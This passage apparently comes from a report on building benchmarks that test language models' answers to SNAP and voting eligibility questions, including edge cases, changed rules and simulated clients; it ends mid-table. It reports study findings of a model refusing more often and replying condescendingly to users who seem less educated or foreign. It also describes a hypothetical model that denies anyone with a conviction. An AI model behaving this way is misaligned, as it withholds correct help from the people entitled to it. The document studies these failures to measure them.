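A test for this cause should supply the rule and change one fact at a time, so that each part of the rule decides one case. Take four North Carolina residents who would all qualify for SNAP apart from any conviction, and whose offences date from 2015. One has no conviction, and one has a Class G drug felony. The other two have Class H drug felonies and have met the state's further condition, but one left prison three months ago and the other a year ago. The correct answers are yes, no, no and yes. A model that ignores the ban will answer yes to all four and get two right. A model that treats every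 ban as permanent will get three right, so the pattern of answers is more informative than the score.

### Rules that have changed

When a rule changes, nearly everything that agencies, charities and newspapers have written about it describes the old version. Text about the new version accumulates later, so a model whose training text ends soon after the change may have seen little of it. The amending statute itself can also be hard to learn from. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that such a statute typically gives only the new wording, not the text it replaces.

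In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured the effect using German statutes. Their test includes 115 questions whose answers changed after November 2024. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email. Before January 2025 the objection had to be a signed letter, but now an email is enough. The researchers chose two models whose training text ended before the changes and compared four ways of answering.

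| Source of the answer | ChatGPT-5.1, correct conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7, correct conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 40.0% | 24.3% |
| Web search | 47.0% | 63.5% |
| Statutes in force on the relevant date, chosen from a table of contents | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Statutes in force on the relevant date, chosen by similarity to the question | 83.5% | 87.0% |

Even the 40 percent figure overstates ability, because many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer that a model could guess. Without search, neither model gave fully correct reasoning for any answer.

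The last two methods worked much better because software read the date in the question and gave the model only the versions of the law in force at that time. Accuracy dropped substantially when the team removed this filter in a smaller trial.

Ordinary web search can fail for reasons other than outdated pages. The two models in this test decided whether to search, so a model may not search at all. It may also find the current rule and still answer from its training. ChatGPT-5.1 fully applied the right version of the law in only 16.5 percent of its answers with web search.

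Search can make an answer worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which outdated documents led a model to change correct answers to wrong ones. Larger models did better if they were told explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying. This suggests that agencies could prevent some errors by putting an end date on old guidance.

Models don't always favour the old rule, though. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a strong bias towards the new one. China replaced several civil statutes with a single Civil Code in 2021, but the old statutes generally still govern disputes about earlier events. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the facts of cases that Chinese courts had decided and asked them to choose the right version of the provisions that applied. All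 nine scored above 70 percent when the new code applied and below 25 percent when the old law did. Most of the errors came from applying the new code to old-law cases.

Missing knowledge of the old law does not fully explain the models' errors. When shown a provision, the models correctly identified whether it came from the code or an earlier statute at least 88 percent of the time. A hint about the rules on timing raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 20 to 47 percent at one reasoning setting.

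The German and Chinese results are compatible if the age of the change matters. The German changes came after the models were trained, while text about the Chinese code had been building up for about five years. A model may therefore give the old rule when a change is recent and the new rule when it is older. The 2025 restrictions on noncitizens, on which the models Vals AI tested scored relatively poorly, would count as a recent change. Someone whose drug offence predates the ban's 1996 cut-off faces the risk that a model will give the new rule when the old one still applies to them.

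Changes in the law concentrate errors among people in unusual situations only if legislators change exceptions more often than default rules. The 2025 budget law changed a number of exceptions, including those for veterans, homeless people and refugees. But in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election test, several of the questions that models answered worst involved recent changes that affected ordinary voters.

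A direct test would be to ask a model about the same person on two dates. Suppose a 40-year-old homeless veteran has no job and no other exemption, and has already received SNAP for three months. In May 2025 the three-month limit did not apply to this person, but in November 2026 it does. The tester should also ask about a rule that didn't change, to check whether mentioning a date is enough to confuse the model. *LexKairos* (2026) uses simpler questions, which name a statute and a date and ask which version was in force. These questions test recall of a law's history, but Huang and colleagues found that a model can recall the history and still apply the wrong version.

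### Questions with several steps

Edge cases might produce more errors simply because they take more steps to answer. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is pᵏ. With p = 0.95:

| Steps | All steps right | At least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 26.5% |

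Answering a question from a parent with a drug conviction could easily take six steps. The model has to establish whether the offence was a drug felony, when the conduct took place, what the state has done about the federal ban, whether this grade of felony qualifies for relief, how many people count as household members, and whose income counts. Even a model with no special weakness on exceptions would then make about five times as many errors as on a one-step question. With seven steps the error rate is 30 percent, the same as the edge-case error rate in the earlier invented example.

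But the errors may not be independent. Without that assumption, six steps that are each right 95 percent of the time could all be right in as few as 70 percent of cases, if no question has more than one error, or as many as 95 percent, if all the errors fall on the same questions. Errors probably cluster to some extent. For example, a model that lacks North Carolina's rules is likely to get both the grade of felony and the waiting period wrong. The formula would then underestimate how often all six steps are right.

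This estimate would be too optimistic if a step becomes harder when it is part of a longer problem, as the results on nested exceptions suggest. However, a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. If an applicant's income is too high, for example, a model can misjudge the effect of a conviction and still correctly conclude that the applicant is ineligible.

Prior and colleagues provide a rough check of whether errors accumulate when a question depends on more provisions. They asked questions about older versions of the law, some depending on one provision and others on several. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the right versions through a table of contents, it reached the correct conclusion on 81.4 percent of the single-provision questions and 78.6 percent of the multi-provision ones. If each provision were an independent step of equal difficulty, even two provisions would have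 reduced accuracy to about 66 percent.

Across the 12 combinations of model and method, the average drop was about seven points. Only one of the 12 differences in average score was statistically significant, and one significant result out of 12 could easily happen by chance. But in the Claude example, the share of answers with fully correct reasoning fell further, from 48.7 to 36.9 percent. Some correct conclusions on harder questions were therefore based on a mistake, which could mislead a user who relies on the explanation.

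Users also can't assume that a model's errors are independent across attempts. When Simpson and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 ten times on each of the seven spacecraft cases it had failed, all 70 answers were wrong, so asking again or taking the majority answer would not have helped.

To find out whether errors compounding across steps explain the wrong answers on edge cases, a tester could ask about each step separately and then ask the whole question. Suppose the accuracies on the separate steps multiply to 74 percent. If the model also gets the whole question right 74 percent of the time, compounding is enough to explain its errors. A result of 60 percent would mean that combining the rules adds difficulty, and 85 percent would mean that errors tend to fall on the same questions or that a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion.

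### Who is asking

A model's reply depends on everything in the conversation, including the user's spelling, any personal details and earlier messages, so two people can get different answers to the same legal question. The difference may come from the training text, or from the later stage when human raters score replies and developers tune the model towards the ones that score well. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model might then learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated.

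Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) offer this as one explanation for their results in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of an invented user before each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on school science and 817 on common misconceptions. The invented users varied in education, English proficiency and country of origin. The models were GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3 8B, so the findings are now mainly of historical interest.

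All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions when the user seemed less educated or less fluent in English. Accuracy tended to drop most for users who seemed both. A further experiment isolated the effect of education by using pairs of biographies that were otherwise nearly identical. The table shows accuracy on the science questions.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
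|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama's scores are harder to interpret because it did much worse with any biography than with none, and it was less accurate for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text itself may have lowered its accuracy.

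Some of Claude's poor results come from refusals, which counted as failures to answer correctly. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent of questions with no user biography. Some of its replies to less educated users were condescending or imitated broken English.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies may exaggerate the effect, because some were close to caricature. In one, a user named Alexei writes in broken English about a small Russian village, fishing and old cars. Few people would introduce themselves this way before asking about food assistance. The study's questions were also unrelated to law.

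Kearney and colleagues asked about law and benefits, and used real conversations instead of artificial biographies. They placed each of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots before a new question that was worded identically for everyone. They then compared how likely Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B were to answer yes or no. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users than men that they were eligible for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility under any of the rules.

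The study didn't check which answers were correct, so it doesn't replicate the 2024 result. The difference could mean more false noes for women, more false yeses for men, or both. The average differences also seem to have been small. Most published estimates for gender and ethnicity correspond to a change of less than three percentage points in the chance of a yes.

Answers to individual questions could vary more, but the team had chosen the legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, so answers to typical legal questions would probably vary less. The two models tended to favour opposite groups on the legal questions, so it is hard to predict which groups a third model would disadvantage. Some people in the original conversations may have stated their age or ethnicity, so the models may have been responding to more than style.

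The Spanish results from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue are better evidence that answers to legal questions can become less accurate when only the asker's language changes, because they come from newer models and the researchers checked the answers against the law. But a different language is a much larger change than a different dialect or level of education.

For the four groups, it is hard to separate the effect of who is asking from the difficulty of the question, because the legally relevant fact is also a fact about the person. "I have a drug conviction" changes which rules apply, and it may also change how a model responds to the user. Adding that sentence to an ordinary question doesn't solve the problem, even in a state where the conviction makes no difference, because a correct answer then requires knowing that the state has opted out.

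A better test keeps the case the same and changes who presents it. A social worker could ask about a client with a conviction, and the client could ask about their own case. Both versions have to contain the same facts, since real clients may leave out something that a social worker would know to mention. If the social worker gets more accurate answers, the law can't be the reason. The tester should also ask ordinary questions in both voices, to see whether the gap is larger for exceptions. Suppose the social worker gets 95 percent accuracy on ordinary questions and 70 percent on exceptions. If the client gets 90 and 65 percent, accuracy drops equally for both kinds of question. If the client gets 94 and 50 percent, most of the drop affects people who need an exception.

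## Writing test questions and establishing the right answers

Telling these causes apart takes questions that differ in a single legal fact, and reference answers that people can trust. Test writers can produce both in six steps:

1. Choose one programme, one place and one date.
2. List every exception in the rule, using the statute, the regulations and the state's manual, and note which exceptions override others.
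3. Write a default scenario in which no exception applies.
4. Change one fact at a time, so that each exception applies in at least one version.
5. Have two experts answer every version separately and then settle their differences.
6. Record the legal source of each answer and the date on which it expires or needs another check.

Each question needs a carefully chosen date, because a state may put a federal rule into effect months after the federal date. According to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), the new restrictions on noncitizens took effect on 4 July 2025. North Carolina put them into effect on 1 February 2026, according to NCDHHS's *FNS 227 Non-Citizen Requirements* (2026). If a question asks whether a refugee in Raleigh could get SNAP in December 2025, an expert who reads the statute and an expert who follows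 the state's manual could give opposite answers. Setting the question in March 2026 removes the conflict.

The second step is the longest, because even a minor provision can contain many exceptions. SNAP lets some households subtract medical costs above $35 a month from their income. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, limits this deduction to the costs of members who are elderly (60 or over) or disabled. Special diets and insurance that pays a lump sum for death or dismemberment never count. A person who receives benefits only as the dependant of a disabled recipient can't claim the deduction. The cost of an attendant can count as a medical expense or as dependent care, but not both.

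DAPLab's *TaxBench*, a tax-preparation test being built at Columbia University, has a good format for such a list. For each of more than 500 planned rules, it specifies the facts needed to apply the rule, and it records which rule governs when several could apply.

That record also keeps the fourth step manageable. A rule with ten yes-or-no exceptions has 1,024 possible combinations of facts, but changing one fact at a time takes only 11 versions, including the default. The writer then adds combinations only where one exception overrides another.

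### Travel to a medical appointment

Gosciak and colleagues wrote one of their SNAP questions about the medical deduction. A client in California wants to deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, and the caseworker has to decide whether the deduction is valid. A card beside the question describes the client. The answer is yes if the client is 60 or over and receives certain Social Security benefits, and no if the client is between 22 and 59 and "not legally disabled". The federal regulation supports both answers, and it lists the reasonable cost of transport to medical treatment as an allowable expense.

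This pair changes two facts at once, age and disability, so a model that wrongly required a client to be both elderly and disabled would still answer both versions correctly. Detecting that mistake requires a question about a client who is only elderly or only disabled.

The card also describes disability imprecisely. Its alternative to "not legally disabled" is "Receives SSI/RSDI", but RSDI covers retirement and survivors' benefits as well as disability benefits. A 45-year-old who receives a survivor's benefit fits that description but may not be disabled. A question should state the fact the rule depends on, which here is that the client receives disability benefits.

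The table shows a fuller set of versions. In each, the client lives alone in California in November 2026, has receipts for the fares and has no other medical costs.

| Client | Monthly fares | Deduction? |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, no disability | $60 | No |
| Aged 45, receives disability benefits | $60 | Yes |
| Aged 67, no disability | $60 | Yes |
| Aged 67, receives disability benefits | $60 | Yes |
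| Aged 67, no disability | $30 | No |
| Aged 67, no disability, health plan repays the fares | $60 | No |

The last row comes from a California rule. According to Meyer's summary for a legal aid organisation, clients can't deduct costs that a Medicare Advantage plan's supplemental benefits have reimbursed. A model that has learned only that older people can deduct medical travel will get the last two rows wrong.

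Age thresholds allow even closer pairs. In Connecticut, medical expenses start to count in the month a person turns 60. An expense from May should therefore count for someone who turns 60 on 31 May but not for someone who turns 60 a day later.

The basic pair also works outside California. Louisiana's manual, *B-650-SNAP Deductions* (2026), allows the same travel costs for elderly and disabled members, although it limits the mileage rate and the cost of lodging. A writer could reuse a yes-or-no question there, but would have to recalculate the answer to any question about the amount.

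### Pairs for convictions, immigration status and guardianship

Each row of the next table describes one person. The third and fourth columns give two versions of the person's case that have different answers. The last column gives a change to the qualifying version that should not affect the answer. Both SNAP applicants live alone, work 25 hours a week and meet the financial limits, so no other rule decides the case.

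| Programme, place and date | Shared facts | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Change that should not matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP, South Carolina, January 2026 | US citizen who committed a felony in 2015 and has completed the sentence | The felony was a burglary, committed to pay for heroin | The felony was selling heroin | No conviction at all |
| SNAP, North Carolina, March 2026 | Adult who came to the US as a refugee in 2024 | Received a green card last month | Has applied for a green card but has no decision | Was granted asylum instead of refugee status |
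| Voting, New York, July 2024 | Citizen aged 25 with a court-appointed guardian | The court left the right to vote in place | The court took away the right to vote | No guardian |

The immigration answers come directly from USDA's guidance. The guidance exempts both former refugees and people granted asylum from the five-year wait, and someone whose application is pending is not yet a permanent resident.

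The federal drug ban covers only felonies with drugs as an element, and the conviction answers apply that wording in South Carolina, the one state that had kept the ban for life. The guardianship answers rely on Linzer and colleagues' summary of New York law, which is why the question is set in July 2024. No expert has confirmed the answers in these two rows, and they remain drafts until a benefits lawyer in South Carolina and an election lawyer in New York check them.

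The immigration guidance can also be used to test two of the four groups together. Suppose a 30-year-old entered the United States in 2023 on a two-year parole, which is temporary permission to be in the country, and received a green card in 2025. Former parolees face the five-year wait, so the answer in March 2026 is no. If the same person is blind or disabled, the wait doesn't apply and the answer is yes.

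### Changes that should leave the answer alone

A test on convictions needs two kinds of pair, as the three South Carolina applicants show. One kind compares an applicant who has no convictions with one who has a disqualifying conviction. A model that turns cautious at any mention of a crime would pass that comparison, so the other kind must include a conviction that isn't disqualifying.

| Model's behaviour | No conviction | Burglary | Selling heroin |
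|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule correctly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ignores convictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers no to anyone with a conviction | Yes | No | No |

The cautious model would pass a test that used only the first and last applicants, even though it would turn away every eligible person with a burglary conviction.Ting the applicant with the burglary as well would reveal this error. If the test used only the first two applicants, a model that ignored convictions altogether would pass. The cautious model fails both of the pairs that include the burglary, while the model that ignores convictions fails only the pair in which the answer changes.

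A model may fail on an unchanged pair because it doesn't know that the ban covers only drug offences, or because it responds differently to people with criminal records even though it knows the rule. The applicant gets the same wrong "no" in either case, but asking the model directly whether a burglary conviction disqualifies anyone would help to separate the two explanations.

Experts need to check unchanged pairs as carefully as the others, because "this fact makes no difference" is itself a legal claim. Even changing a client's age from 58 to 62 changes the answer to a question about medical costs. Gosciak and colleagues varied the client's age or gender in most of the questions they gave to caseworkers, but kept the age fixed where changing it would have altered the question. After the experiment, they still found two questions that used "she" and "her" even when the card described a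 man, and they dropped both from their comparison of men and women.

### How the largest set of SNAP questions came about

Gosciak and colleagues based their 770 questions on mistakes recorded in SNAP cases. State auditors regularly re-examine a sample of these cases and note what went wrong in each. From the 2017 to 2022 records, the team kept only mistakes by agencies, such as misapplying a policy or disregarding something the client had reported. They sorted these mistakes by which part of the case was wrong (the housing deduction, for example) and how it was wrong, then kept the frequent combinations.

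GPT-4 then wrote five multiple-choice questions for each combination, imitating examples that the team had refined with experts in SNAP policy. When its questions were poor, the experts wrote better examples and the team tried again. Quality control auditors from two states chose the final set from more than 3,400 candidates, edited the wording and confirmed the answers.

The right answer depends on who the client is in only 25 of the 770 questions, about 3 percent. The team's method probably explains much of this. The team used cut-offs such as 200 recorded instances, which would remove mistakes about rules that few people encounter. It also instructed GPT-4 to leave demographic details out of the questions and added them afterwards on the card. The card covers age, citizenship, disability, employment and gender, but not convictions or guardianship. Three of the 89 questions that the team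 used with caseworkers described a household with noncitizens.

Even so, the 25 questions are a useful model for others. The caseworkers saw four of them and did worse on those than on the rest of the questions they answered. The other 745 could supply ordinary questions and unchanged pairs.

The auditors were less reliable at predicting which questions would be hard. Before the experiment, they labelled each question easy, medium or hard. About half of the labels changed when the team relabelled the questions by how well unaided caseworkers answered them. A test should therefore identify its edge cases by the structure of the rule rather than by an expert's sense of what is difficult.

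Multiple choice made the answers easier to verify, but it also made the questions easier. A benefits chatbot from the company Nava got 85 percent of the 89 questions right with the options and 76 percent when it answered in its own words. The options may prompt a model to include an exception it would otherwise have left out.

### Where the cases can come from

Error records are one of four main sources of test cases. Cases drawn from them focus on mistakes that really happen, but trained officials made those mistakes while processing applications. A chatbot could make different ones, and there are few error records for rules that officials handle well.

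Questions from a legal aid helpline or a chatbot's logs have the most realistic wording. People use everyday terms and leave out facts that turn out to matter. But these questions don't come with answers, few concern any given exception, and all are from people who thought to ask.

They also raise the most serious privacy problem. A message that mentions a conviction, a county and three children may identify its writer even without a name, and a message about immigration status could expose someone to deportation. The usual remedy is to alter the details, but that can change which law applies. For a SNAP question, changing an age from 43 to 47 is probably safe, but changing it from 58 to 61 is not. Changing the date of an offence by a few months could move it past the cut-off for the drug ban. The safest approach is to list the facts that determine the answer, write a new story around them,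 and have an expert answer the new question.

Experts can also invent cases. Each of Vals AI's scenarios, for example, has an opening question and background facts that the user reveals if the model asks. Of the four methods, only this one can guarantee a case for every exception on the list. But experts tend to write the user's part in expert language. An invented applicant who mentions "a Class H controlled substance felony" has already classified the offense, which is part of what the model would otherwise have to do.

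Finally, software can generate households and calculate the answers. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* draws American households from an enhanced version of the Current Population Survey, a government survey, and runs them through a computer model of tax and benefit law. Language models have to estimate amounts such as a household's tax credits without tools. Once the software exists, adding a thousand cases takes almost no extra work, and the cases don't tell any real person's story.

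However, a generated household has only the characteristics in the data. The Current Population Survey covers disability and citizenship but not criminal convictions or guardianship, so a tester would have to add those facts and make sure the software had rules for them.

Questions invented by experts are the best starting point for a test of all four groups, because coverage matters most. Real questions can then supply the wording, and error records can show which exceptions need extra versions.

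### Rules written as code

Software can calculate reference answers only if somebody has translated the law into code, an approach known as "rules as code". Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments that tested whether language models could do this translation. A team at Georgetown University ran the experiments between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly with GPT-4o.

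In one experiment, the team gave GPT-4o a template listing the kinds of rule a programme has and asked it to fill in each state's values. Without policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in any state, but it got all the citizenship and work requirements right, which were the rules most likely to be the same everywhere. Congress has since rewritten SNAP's citizenship and work requirements, so a model with the same training would now probably get those wrong too. Supplying the documents made the values more accurate.

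Writing working code was harder. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o produced unstable code that gave incorrect results. Detailed instructions improved the code, but its results were only partly correct. When the team split the task into stages and fed each stage's output into the next, the final code didn't run. Newer models write far better code, but the main risk the team identified is that code can miss how rules depend on one another. For example, the gross income limit changes if a household has an elderly or disabled member. Code that misses this connection will run without an error message and give wrong answers about eligibility.

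Such a bug would be especially harmful in a test of edge cases. Suppose a programmer leaves out the exemption from the gross income limit, and the code produces answers for 1,000 households, 100 of which include a disabled member. If the exemption would have decided 30 of those 100 cases, the code labels 30 eligible households ineligible. A model that had never learned the exemption but made no other mistakes would score 100 percent. A model that made no mistakes at all would appear to have an error rate of 30 percent on households with a disabled member and zero on the others, giving a concentration ratio of 10 that was entirely due to the bug.

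A software bug affects every answer that depends on the same rule, while an expert who misreads one case usually gets only that answer wrong. PolicyEngine is careful to call its results reference outputs, "not administrative truth". Its US model has more than 95,000 parameters, far too many to check by hand for a single test.

Testers can still look for bugs where they would do the most damage. An expert should work out the right answer by hand for at least one household for each exception on the list, and one for each combination of exceptions that interact. If several strong models agree but the code gives a different answer, someone should reread the law before counting the difference as an error. Comparing the code with a state's own system would be better still, but the Georgetown team reported that no US government agency made its eligibility code open source.

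### Unsettled law and experts who disagree

The rule on former refugees shows how quickly an official answer can change. Gray (2025) argued in *Memo on HR1 and SNAP Humanitarian Restrictions*, dated 30 October 2025, that refugees who obtained green cards were still exempt from the five-year wait. The next day USDA issued its own memo to the states, *Alien SNAP Eligibility*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USDA issues memo on the implementation of SNAP eligibility* summarises that guidance as generally imposing the wait on these refugees. The refugee organisation CWS called the guidance contradictory in *Federal Food Assistance Eligibility Changes Impacting Refugees and Immigrants* and reported that some states were wrongly cutting people off.

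The department settled the point in the refugees' favour in its December guidance, then reissued the guidance to correct a typing error in that answer. Congress had not changed the law in the meantime. A test written in November could therefore have marked a correct reading of the statute as wrong.

It is better to label such questions as contested and report their results separately than to leave them out. Omitting them is simplest, but it makes the test easier in the area it is meant to examine. The reference answer can be a description of the dispute, and a response that confidently gave either side's view would not match it. Once an authority settles the point, the question can join the main set with a new date.

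Experts can also disagree about settled guidance. For example, someone may have entered on parole for two years in January 2020 and received a green card in 2025. USDA's chart lists former parolees as subject to the five-year wait after they become permanent residents, so one expert might conclude that this person must wait until 2030. But another answer in the same document counts the five years from when a person first gains a qualifying status, and its footnote includes parolees. On that reading, the wait ended in January 2025. The second reading seems better because it gives effect to both passages, but a busy reviewer could easily miss it.

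The experts should answer separately before they see each other's work, and they shouldn't start from a language model's draft, which swayed some of the annotators in the French immigration test. It helps if they have different backgrounds, because a caseworker knows what the office does and a lawyer knows whether the statute allows it. Auditors who specialise in SNAP payments may not know much about guardianship and voting.

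Testers should publish how often the two experts agreed at first, with separate figures for default and exception questions. Mistakes in the reference answers can by themselves create a gap in scores between the two types of question. If 2 percent of the default answers and 10 percent of the exception answers were wrong, a perfect model would score eight points lower on exceptions.

### Sources and expiry dates

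Question writers should record the law itself as their source wherever possible, because summaries blur details. The federal regulation allows medical costs "in excess of" $35. An Alameda County handbook accordingly starts California's current standard deduction at $35.01, but LSNC's *Extension of CalFresh Standard Medical Expense Deduction* gives the threshold as "at least $35". The recorded answer for a client with exactly $35 of costs would therefore depend on which source the writer had used.

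Labelling questions by whether their source is public would also separate failures caused by inaccessible sources from ones that a better model could avoid. In Vals AI's Missouri example, the model could not find which method the state uses to remove unused benefits, and it reported that the state's policy memos were behind a password. An answer that omits the method is still incomplete for the user, but the remedy is for Missouri to publish the memos.

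Different parts of the same answer can go out of date at different times. In California, most households with deductible medical costs get a flat deduction instead of deducting their actual costs. It was $120 a month until 30 September 2024 and has been $150 since. LSNC's *CalFresh medical deduction for medical travel* still gives the older figure. The state has extended the $150 deduction to 30 September 2029, so the answer to a question about the amount has a known expiry date. The rule that travel counts as a medical cost has no scheduled end.

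Many other figures change every year. Los Angeles County DPSS's *CalFresh COLA* lists increases to the minimum benefit, the utility allowances and the housing deduction that took effect on 1 October 2025. Any answer that depends on one of these should expire on 30 September. Where the law sets no end date, the writer can set a review date, perhaps six months ahead, and review the answer sooner if a legislature takes up a relevant bill.

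Expired questions are worth keeping with their original dates, because pairing each one with its updated version can show whether a model has learned the new rule or still gives the old one.

### Keeping the questions out of training data

If a test's questions and answers appear in a model's training text, the model may reproduce the answers without being able to apply the rule. This is called leakage or contamination, and it makes scores too high. Including the regulations in the training text doesn't cause this problem, because a model that has learned the law from them can apply it to new cases.

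The standard precaution is to keep some questions private. Gosciak and colleagues provide their held-back questions only on separate request and require contact details to download the rest. Vals AI uses its scored scenarios only for published results. Questions can still leak, because anyone who downloads a file can post it elsewhere, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the private questions to the company that makes it. Testers should therefore ask for terms that forbid the company from training on the questions.

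A model that can search the web could also find the answers during the test. Testers should block the pages that carry the benchmark and check the model's search log for copies of it.

Generated cases protect better against memorization. Changing the seed, the number that controls the random selection, lets PolicyEngine draw a new set of households, so a model would gain little from having memorized the old ones.

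Matched pairs can also help detect leakage. If a model has memorised a published question, it may repeat the published answer even after the tester changes the fact that decides the case. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of the published versions right but only 60 percent of new versions that change one fact, while a model trained before publication gets about 60 percent of both. Memorisation would be the most likely explanation. The tester needs the older model's scores because the gap could otherwise mean that the new versions are harder.

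## Running the questions as conversations and grading the answers

A question that states every relevant fact is easy to grade, but few users write that way. Someone with an old drug conviction may ask whether they can get food stamps and mention only their income, because they don't know the conviction matters. A test that always mentions the conviction can't show whether a model would ask about it. But if the test stops at the user's opening message, the question may have no right answer, since in South Carolina the answer depends on whether the user has a drug conviction.

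In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much people leave out. They showed 16 students the facts of Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then had them write to a legal assistant from memory, as the plaintiff. Two details decided each case. The students without legal training included 68.1 percent of these details and the law students 86.6 percent, although their messages were about equally long. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 lacked at least one decisive detail. People know their own cases better than these students did, but they may hide an embarrassing fact, so the figures are only a rough guide to eligibility questions.

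The team then gave incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. Only 4 to 7 percent of the replies stated that more information was needed, while 34 to 41 percent predicted the outcome outright. The rest gave general advice, including the 32 percent of GPT-5.4's replies that explained how the answer depended on the missing facts.

### What conversation adds to the scores

Vals AI tested 12 models on its SNAP questions with and without web search, and with and without a conversation. The table shows the average share of rubric criteria that the models met.

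| | One message and one reply | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Conversation added about 25 points, and search added about five. Vals AI attributes the gain from conversation to follow-up questions and compares it with the value of a good interview by a caseworker.

The gain from conversation was much smaller in the version that Vals AI published in June, at 7.6 points for the same 12 models without search. Most of the difference comes from the single-reply scores, which averaged 41.1 percent in June and 28.2 percent in the revised version. The conversation scores rose from 48.8 to 52.7 percent. The company doesn't explain the change. The models may have received more of the user's background in the opening message in June, but that is a guess.

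### Simulated clients

GPT-5.5 played the SNAP client in every conversation, using an opening question and some background information for each scenario. Vals AI reports that GPT-5.5 followed its instructions with 99.89 percent fidelity.

That figure is reassuring only if the instructions are sound. In the published Missouri example, about unused benefits on a payment card, the background lists points that a good answer should make but contains no facts about the client. One of the points is the rule that Missouri removes benefits 274 days after it issues them. The simulated client never revealed this rule, but it asked which method Missouri uses and how the notice would arrive, and both subjects were on the list. The tested model asked no questions, so any gain in this conversation came from the client's questions.

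One transcript can't show how common this is. Other scenarios do give the client real facts to reveal, such as the size of a work bonus. Longer conversations also let models do more research. Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 7.3 searches per question when it could reply only once and 18.8 when it could hold a conversation.

To find out how much of the gain comes from asking for facts, a tester needs a version of each scenario that states all the facts at the start. Zhang and colleagues included these versions in their main test, which used 432 Chinese civil judgments. Models predicted whether the court would uphold each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. The scores measure agreement with the court, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

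| Model | Incomplete facts, no questions | Incomplete facts, up to three rounds of questions | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions closed only 40 percent of the gap for Claude Opus 5, 26 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Extra turns didn't help by themselves. When the team constructed conversations whose questions avoided the missing facts, all three models did worse than with no questions.

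The same three versions would work for eligibility questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of ordinary questions when given all the facts and 85 percent in conversation, but for edge cases it scores 80 and 55 percent. Failing to obtain the facts then lowers its score by 5 points on ordinary questions and 25 points on edge cases. A test that stated every fact would show a gap of 10 points between ordinary questions and edge cases, instead of the 30-point gap in conversation.

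The simulated client's instructions should contain facts about the client's life but not the law or the expected answer. The client should reveal a fact only when the model asks for it. Zhang and colleagues tested their simulated client by having experts question it about 72 cases. It gave a sufficient answer to 94 percent of direct questions and 92 percent of questions in everyday language. In 3 to 6 percent of replies, it revealed facts it should have withheld. When the team removed a fact from its instructions, it replied that it didn't know 93 percent of the time.

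Real clients are less helpful than this. When the simulated client was vague at first, Claude Opus 5's score dropped from 0.518 to 0.478. When the client gave incomplete or mistaken information and corrected it a turn later, the score was 0.450. *DLawBench* (2026), another test of legal consultations, requires models to separate what clients believe from what they can prove. The same requirement would be useful in a test about convictions, because someone may describe a dismissed charge as a felony, or believe that a court has cleared their record when it hasn't.

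### Using code to decide what to ask

Software can work out from the policy which facts are still missing, rather than leaving a model to judge what to ask. Toles, Balwani and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making*, using BeNYfits, a benchmark they built from 82 benefits and services available in New York City. The tested model receives the eligibility requirements in plain English and asks a simulated user about a household of up to six people, one question at a time. When it decides it has enough information, it predicts whether the household qualifies for each benefit. The reference answers come from programs that the team wrote by hand, one for each benefit.

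The researchers also used these programs to choose cases. They generated 10,000 random households, recorded which lines of code each one triggered, and picked 56 that together covered the same routes through the rules as all 10,000. This "diverse" set includes unusual ways to qualify or be disqualified that a random sample of 56 would probably miss. In a second set of 25 households, characteristics such as age and housing occur at realistic frequencies.

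The team's own agent, ProADA, starts by having GPT-4o translate each programme's requirements into a Python function. Software runs the function with no information about the household. When the function needs a missing fact, such as someone's age, it stops with an error, and a language model turns the missing item into a question for the user. The model converts the reply into a value the function can use, and the software runs the function again. This repeats until every function returns yes or no.

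The next table gives averages over the two sets. F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and combines the share of eligible cases that a method finds with the share of its yes answers that are correct.

| Method | Model that talks to the user | F1 | Turns per conversation |
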